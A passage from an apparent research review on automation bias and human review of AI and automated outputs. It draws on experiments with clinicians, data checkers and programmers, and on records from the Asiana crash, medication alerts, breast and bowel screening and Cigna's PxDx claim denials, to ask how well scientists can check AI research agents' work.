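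The form of the advice may also matter. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished answer on the same scale they had to use, and could simply agree with it. Qazi's physicians also had prepared recommendations. In Goh's trial, physicians had a tool they could consult, so they had to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. None of these teams compared the two formats directly, so this is a guess. If it is correct, researchers would defer more to an agent that delivers a complete manuscript with an "approve" button than to one that answers their questions.

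Explanations haven't made much difference. The software in Dratsch's experiment displayed a heatmap with its results, and radiologists still followed the wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations more directly by giving clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, with and without explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This fits Fok and Weld's point that explaining how a system reached its answer doesn't necessarily make the answer easier to check.

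### What expertise protects against

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that expertise helps. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate wrong by at least 33 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation.

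The early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were suitable and 45.3% when they were wrong. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. Calculated as for the mammograms, the rejection difference was at least 23 points for the early group and at least 80 for the advanced group. The most dangerous errors were low risk estimates for cancers. With these, the early group's accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, while the advanced group's stayed high.

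The advanced residents also knew when to distrust the AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in the suitable estimates and 1 in the wrong ones. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. Lee and See would call this a difference in resolution. The early-stage residents found the wrong estimates somewhat less believable, but not enough to act on their doubt.

The residents resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch's radiologists, even though some of those radiologists had been practising for decades. The most likely reason is that the residents didn't read any images. They worked from written descriptions of the findings, which two radiologists had edited to fit the correct category. An advanced resident who knew what those findings meant could see that the risk estimate was wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had to work out what was in the image while a suggestion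 was already influencing how they looked at it. Expertise seems to protect people best when they only need to recognise clear evidence against the advice.

Experts are also good at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists' average bias score was 4.0, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

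There is less reason to expect experts to notice what an AI has left out. The radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed, apparently because they searched less. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. The physicians in Qazi's experiment had learned how language models work and how to question them, but bad advice still lowered their scores. The advanced residents, who did better, had more training in radiology, but Dusunceli Atman and colleagues don't report that these residents knew more about AI.

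For AI-produced research, the expertise that matters is therefore likely to be in the particular method under review. A statistician who reads an agent's regression output may be in a similar position to the advanced residents, if the output is complete and clearly contradicts the agent's summary. The same statistician may be closer to the early-stage residents when approving the agent's choice of cell line, where seniority won't help much. A research project that an agent runs from start to finish can easily include several methods that its supervisor has never used.

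## Experiments on checking AI-generated text, data and code

Unlike clinicians, who judge advice about a patient, the supervisor of an AI research agent has to judge numbers, code and written conclusions. Several recent experiments used this kind of material, but most participants were online workers, programmers or business staff, not scientists.

### Numbers extracted from a table

Bengio and colleagues use the randomised experiment *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) as their main example. In it, 2,784 online workers in the United States each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

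Beck and colleagues randomly varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether participants who marked a figure as incorrect had to type in the right one or only click. A random half could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

On average, participants judged about 67% of those seven figures correctly, only about ten points better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure unread. Approving every figure would have given them 43%.

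How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for which emissions to count, although every screen showed those rules. Assuming each of the four wrong figures was of a different type, participants rejected about two-thirds of the wrong figures and one-third of the correct ones, a rejection difference of roughly 34 points. Most of the false rejections came from one table, which only 21% of participants judged correctly. Judging it required knowledge of two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

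This pattern fits Lyell and Coiera's theory about difficult checks. But it doesn't prove that effort was the reason, because some participants may have tried to apply the rules without understanding them.

Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They spent almost as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), and their correct and incorrect decisions took equally long. In the life-support simulation, people who caught the false diagnosis had slowed down when they reached the contradiction, but these averages show no similar slowdown. A laboratory that timed its reviewers on a task like this one couldn't have used the times to tell which decisions to trust.

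The accuracy of the first three figures made no difference to how people judged the rest. This is only weak evidence against the idea that early successes make people careless, because three figures may be too few to have that effect. The reviewer in the worked model stops checking only after 11 sound outputs, and Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Participants who overlooked the early errors would also have had little reason to become warier.

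### When rejecting takes more work than approving

Participants who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research, where people learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and avoid them. A participant who suspected an error could finish the table with one click on "Correct", or search for the right value and type it in. When the suspicion was weak, the extra work apparently led some participants to click "Correct".

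But the same requirement also made people reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. Since more than half of the figures were wrong, accuracy could hold steady only if the rate of false rejections fell by more percentage points than the rate of catches. Measured by the rejection difference, people under the requirement were therefore at least as good at telling right figures from wrong ones. Their criterion changed, in that they needed more evidence before rejecting a figure. One possible reason is that someone who looks for the right value sometimes finds that the AI had already given it.

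The implications for a laboratory depend on which mistake it wants to avoid. If a reviewer can approve an agent's paper with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, this experiment suggests that the reviewer will approve more flawed papers and reject fewer sound ones. Patent examiners face a similar imbalance. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's figures and another correct the ones that the first group rejects, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

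The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small (£0.75 on top of £1.95), and participants may have doubted that they could reach the top 10%. They may also have already been trying as hard as they could, without knowing the accounting rules well enough to do better.

### Attitudes to AI and the detection of errors

About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. Their answers predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with more negative views of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall.

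The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so part of their advantage may come from the unusually high share of wrong figures in the experiment. When four figures in seven are wrong, rejecting an extra 5% of all figures, right or wrong, raises accuracy by about 0.7 points. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, it would lower accuracy by 4.5 points. Beck and colleagues didn't vary the error rate in the last seven tables, so the experiment can't show whether sceptics would be better at reviewing an agent that is usually right, though they would probably still let fewer errors through.

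These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptical people may be careful for other reasons. Still, Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to view AI favourably and might therefore miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. Scientists who choose to work with research agents presumably also tend to view AI favourably.

### Data analyses with known flaws

A reviewer can check an extracted figure against the table, but an analysis can contain errors that no single number reveals. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) distinguishes two common faults. In the first, the code computes the right result but the AI describes it wrongly. In the second, the code leaves out a step, such as restricting the data to one age group, and the AI accurately describes a wrong result. Comparing the claim with the output exposes only the first fault.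 To find the second, a reviewer has to ask what the code should have done.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-produced analyses of sales data, each with at least one known flaw. The participants saw an accurate plain-language description of the method and results, but not the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants first restated the method in their own words. The three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay.

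Even under these conditions, the participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. Most participants also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, which a marketing professional would be expected to think of.

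Participants were better at spotting errors in what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out. For example, none named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales model. The radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment had the same difficulty with cancers that the AI left unmarked. In research, a missing control or an untested alternative explanation would be an error of this kind.

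Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. When the description set out the AI's method as separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the untested prices. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, though they had little to do with the flaws people found there. These differences are only suggestive, because each version had nine participants and the analyses were newly generated.

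The participants weren't data analysts, so their position was similar to that of a scientist who approves an agent's work in an unfamiliar method. Such a scientist may understand every sentence in the description of the work and still not know what to object to.

### Programmers reviewing code

Programmers are closer to expert reviewers, and code review is part of their normal work. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. Each file had about 77 lines and several planted faults, and the time limit was ten minutes. Humans had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

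Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. Khojah and colleagues used the distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations as a measure of thoroughness, and it didn't change. The researchers didn't score how many faults participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. Participants may have looked longer because they were checking more closely or because they had more difficulty deciding what to make of the code.

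Experiments that did score decisions had mixed results, according to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In one with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and repaired the code better. In another, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This supports Lyell and Coiera's theory better than their own prescribing experiment did, because Singh and colleagues measured whether people accepted incorrect work.

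Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Singh's result is a reason for caution about such answers, since developers may sincerely intend to hold AI code to a higher standard and still fail to do so when they review a particular revision.

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which 21 programmers spent 22.4% of their session thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. These suggestions were short, and the programmers saw them as they typed and understood them in context. A reviewer of an agent's finished experiment would have to reconstruct more of the work before starting to check it.

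Confidence is also a poor guide to whether the checking worked. Rahman and colleagues describe a security experiment in which 47 participants wrote less secure code when they had an AI assistant but were more confident that it was secure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied 350 people who labelled texts where several answers could be reasonable. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident but not faster.

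### Learning with AI and reviewing later

Bainbridge predicted that later generations of operators would lack the skills that manual work had taught their predecessors. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested part of this prediction with 52 programmers. None of them had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

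The group with AI scored 17% lower, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin compared the question types only after seeing the data, so that pattern needs confirmation. A plausible explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups read code as they worked.

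If the pattern is real, a reviewer who has learned a method with AI may be able to follow an agent's script quite well but be poor at seeing why it fails. The reviewer would probably feel competent, because the script makes sense to them.

Participants used the assistant in different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns from screen recordings:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
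|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable participants may have asked better questions. Still, the groups in the first and last rows both had the AI write the code, and the two people in the last row spent about four and a half minutes longer than those in the first and scored more than twice as high. This is compatible with a junior scientist being able to delegate an analysis and learn from it, provided they then work out why it is right.

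Shen and Tamkin measured learning within about an hour, not the loss of an established skill, and their quiz didn't include reviewing an agent's work. They expect agents that need no prompting along the way to reduce learning more, since composing questions made people think about the task.

### Explanations, confidence scores and thinking first

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that AI explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. In an experiment cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, explanations made people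 more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The review left out conference proceedings, where much of the research on human-computer interaction appears, and treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable. Its conclusion also covers very different kinds of explanation. The separate steps that helped Virk and Liu's participants have little in common with an agent's fluent account of why its method is sound.

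Reviewers could in principle use confidence scores to decide where to look. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its reliability on each case, but didn't by itself improve their decisions. To correct the AI, a person also has to know something that it doesn't. A low score on an agent's proof is therefore useful mainly if someone in the laboratory can check the proof.

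Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to engage with the evidence, since greater effort in verification reduced complacency. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach with designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a laboratory that let its reviewers choose their own software would probably lose the protection.

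Thinking first is also less useful if the person arrives at the same wrong answer as the AI. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that agreed with their own initial errors. Virk and Liu's participants had engaged with each analysis enough to restate its method but still missed most of the flaws. Restating a method may mainly test whether someone understands it, but finding a flaw requires a standard to compare the method with.

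A reviewer of a new experiment seldom has a first answer to compare with the result, but can decide beforehand on a condition for accepting it, like the one suggested for T10. None of these experiments tested that approach on research results.

### Algorithm aversion

Separate research has found that people reject good automated advice. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well, leads to under-reliance. Beck and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 finding that people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, although the algorithms were more accurate overall.

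The same person can show both aversion and automation bias, because the two often concern different decisions. Someone may refuse to use an agent after one embarrassing error. But when they have to review the agent's work under a deadline, they still have to find the next error, and they can distrust the agent without knowing where that error is.

Reviewers' aversion to AI-assisted work may fade as AI use becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) cites a study of code review at a large technology company, where reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves accounted for the entire penalty against colleagues who used it. In the paper's own experiment, people accustomed to AI rated identical code and its author differently depending on the author's seniority, but not on whether the code was labelled as AI-assisted. If the same holds in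 science, a well-known name on an agent's paper could do more to reassure reviewers than an AI disclosure does to alert them.

### When adding a person lowers performance

A human check might not improve the result even if people, on average, trusted AI neither too much nor too little. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Measured against the better of the two, combinations tended to lose performance on decision tasks and did relatively better on tasks that involved creating content. They gained performance when the human was better alone and lost it when the AI was. Providing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

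In the experiments, a person and an AI usually answered the same question. A reviewer only has to check an answer, which can be much easier than finding one, so the finding is less discouraging for review than it would otherwise be. But if the agent is also better than the reviewer at judging whether its answer is sound, the average result suggests that the reviewer's changes may do more harm than good. The experiments predate current research agents, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how often agents are now better at this than their reviewers.

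### The distance from expert review

Of these experiments, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) had the participants who most resembled scientific reviewers, but it didn't test whether they caught errors. People with relevant expertise edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference, and other experts accepted or rejected the results. When the editors didn't know where an abstract had come from, they changed AI-generated ones less than human-written ones, often because the AI text seemed more readable. Editors with doctorates changed the AI text more than other editors did. The reviewers' decisions didn't depend on the abstract's source.

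Leaving a good abstract alone is reasonable, so fewer edits aren't evidence of bias. But the result suggests that researchers respond to the quality of the prose when deciding how much to edit, so an agent's polished writing could discourage changes even when the experiment is unsound.

Beck's participants had less relevant knowledge than a scientist, but their job was easier because the evidence was on one screen and most of the figures took under a minute to check. The programmers had suitable expertise, but they checked short files and were not responsible for what happened to the code afterwards. A scientist has more time and a reputation to protect, but must look for faults that may be spread across code, data and text.

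Error rates differ as well. Beck's AI was wrong on four of the last seven figures, and Virk and Liu's was flawed every time. Reviewers of a better agent would encounter errors less often, and in the visual-search experiments, making targets rarer led people to miss a larger share of them. All these experiments also lasted a single session or less, so they don't capture habits that people form over months. In real repositories, reviewers' approval rate for AI agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as the reviewers gained experience, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026).

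## Accidents and routine records from cockpits, hospitals and insurers

Workplace records of pilots, doctors and insurance staff can capture habits that form over months, in decisions where mistakes have real consequences. But these records seldom show which automated outputs were wrong.

### The crash of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the sequence of events.

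The aircraft was well above its intended path five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The pilot, the instructor monitoring the approach and a third crew member observing all missed the change.

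At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at exactly the intended 137 knots, so a quick glance at the airspeed would have been reassuring. But the speed was falling rapidly, the engines were still idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

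According to AINonline (2014), the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". The formal finding is more complicated and lists four probable causes, which are the mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of speed, and the delay in abandoning the landing. Investigators attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation, and also faulted Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Dekker and Hollnagel would have good reason to object to reducing all this to complacency.

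An accident report can show how a failure of monitoring led to a crash, but it can't show how often monitoring fails, because investigators don't see the flights on which a crew stopped watching the speed and landed safely. Suppose crews neglect the speed on one approach in 100, and one in a million of those approaches ends in a crash. The result is one crash per 100 million approaches. The result is the same if crews neglect the speed on one approach in 10,000 and one in 10,000 of those ends in a crash. Crash counts alone therefore can't show whether the lapse is common or whether it is rarer but more likely to be fatal. For the same reason, a notorious AI-written paper with an obvious error would reveal little about how often researchers approve work they haven't checked.

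### Medication alerts and the habit of dismissal

Hospital prescribing software records every alert it gives and whether the prescriber followed it, so researchers can calculate how often prescribers override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

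An override may be the right decision. In the systematic review, the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Two of the larger evaluations show that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions.

At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Many of the alerts were false alarms, partly because the software didn't use patient information such as heart rhythm measurements. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of all the alerts.

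*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices in the United States whose software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers there overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts, a smaller share than at the hospital. But assessors judged nearly a third of the 496 overrides they examined inappropriate, and some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The hospital's prescribers may have made better decisions about their alerts, though the comparison is rough because the assessors used different standards and the primary care sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most.

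Even a low rate of bad overrides can matter when there are many alerts. If the overrides the pharmacists reviewed were typical, about 1,100 of the hospital's 33,900 overrides needed a change.

People can learn from false alarms to dismiss warnings without reading them. Suppose a prescriber receives drug alerts of which three in 100 matter, and each takes ten seconds to read. Reading them all takes about five and a half minutes for every useful warning. Closing an alert unread takes a second and is the right decision 97 times in 100. The prescriber seldom sees any harm from doing so, and gives the next alert less attention. After enough false alarms, the prescriber may close the window before reading the name of the drug, and miss the three important warnings too.

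Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop is similar, but there the automation is reliable and people learn to accept its output without reading it. In both cases, the decision stops depending on what the system found, and the rejection difference falls towards zero. Lyell's students, who mostly obeyed wrong alerts, might have behaved differently after a year of daily interruptions.

The software's records don't show whether a prescriber read an alert before overriding it. Alanazi and colleagues found that the most common reason prescribers gave for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). If the prescribers did what they said, they had understood the warnings and acted on them, but they may instead have picked a convenient answer. A laboratory that makes reviewers explain why they dismissed an automated warning would have to check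 some of the explanations to learn anything from them.

### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Researchers can measure the quality of decisions more directly in mammography, because they can find out later which women had cancer. In the late 1990s, clinics in the United States began to use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at again.

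Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this increase could have been due to chance. Overall, radiologists became worse at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it.

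Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied later, digital equipment in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Across more than 600,000 mammograms, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they used the software. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. Omission errors could explain this result, if radiologists searched unmarked areas less carefully. But the study did not randomly assign the software, so the women or the clinics may also have differed.

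Newer software has done much better in MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest score. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity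 Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not worse by this measure.

The AI in the Swedish trial was more accurate than the older software, and it was also used differently. The older software marked the images but left radiologists with the same number of images to read. The Swedish AI also selected images for a second reader, so radiologists spent more of their time on images likely to show cancer. A higher proportion of the images the second readers saw showed cancer, which may have helped, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

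A cancer that the AI gave a low score had only one reader, who may have been less careful because of the score. The trial shows that any harm of this kind was too small to cancel the benefits of the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes.

A laboratory could try the same arrangement by using an AI system to choose which experiments need a second reviewer, but it would need to know that the risk scores were accurate. The Swedish researchers could follow the women and count the missed cancers, while a laboratory may never find out which of the papers scored as low-risk were wrong.

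### Endoscopists who went back to working without AI

Bainbridge also predicted that people who work with automated help would get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel.

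As Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists had done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced an AI system and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points is large for such a short time, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so seasonal changes or differences between the patients could also explain the drop.

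A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a growth at least 5 mm across.

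| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI. Six of the 13 endoscopists did worse in the last phase, without AI, than in the first, five did better, and Pedersen and colleagues classed two as unchanged. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss in that group. The experienced group did more than a thousand, so a loss as large as the Polish one is less likely there, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

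Pedersen and colleagues think the timing could explain the disagreement. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in some procedures when they did others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The decline in Poland might be a temporary effect of switching back and forth. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when they had AI, and that habit could carry over into the next unassisted procedure. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it hadn't improved their results.

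The Polish arrangement is probably more realistic for scientists, because a researcher who uses an agent will usually do some analyses with it and some alone in the same week. However, both studies measured searching, not how well people check an AI system's work. Searching is only part of reviewing an experiment, and the studies provide little evidence about skills such as judging whether a control is suitable.

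### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The clearest record of sign-off in name only comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it considered particular tests and treatments acceptable. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

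In two months of 2022, according to internal documents, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and that 50 claims took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

At that average speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. This leaves little room for a few careful reviews among many quick ones. A batch of 50 takes one minute, so a doctor who spent that minute on a single claim would have had no time for the other 49. Cigna's target for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance was much longer, at four minutes, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP (Physicians for a National Health Program). Even so,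 some of the company's doctors reportedly complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

Nobody planted errors in the claims, so a rejection difference can't be calculated. It is also less necessary here, because a doctor who hasn't opened a patient's file can't respond to anything in it. But the timings don't show how many denials were wrong. The list may have been right in most cases, just as an AI agent may be right in most of the papers a researcher approves unread.

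At least one denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a Maryland man's vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals would reveal few such errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The doctors would therefore have received little feedback about their mistakes, while their monthly scorecards showed how many cases they had cleared.

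According to ProPublica's sources, Cigna designed the process so that doctors wouldn't need to open the files, which made denying small claims cheaper than paying them. This was probably not automation bias in the usual sense. Parasuraman and Riley would call it abuse of automation, because the cause was the design of the job. Telling these doctors to be more careful would have achieved little without also giving them more time.

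Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, and as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It also says that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, and compares the process to one that the government's Medicare programme uses. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna says that a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, that no more than 50 go to a physician at a time, and that PxDx denials are less than 1% of its claims.

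The important dispute is whether the doctors reviewed each claim individually. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to what they did. Cigna's 50-claim limit matches the former doctor's description of the batches, but none of these statements explains how someone could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in California. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because medical directors had used the software. The judge rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each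 request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling interprets the plans but doesn't establish what Cigna did, because at that stage the judge had to assume most of the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed every patient's direct claim for unpaid benefits. He also ruled that three of them could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed it had not used PxDx on their claims. Cigna (2025) then formally denied that its decisions had broken federal benefits law.

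The case is still unresolved. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a scheduling agreement between the two sides, mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut and nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California patients have asked to represent a class of three million people. A trial could provide evidence about how many of the denials were wrong, which the news reports lack.

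### Rules that require a human

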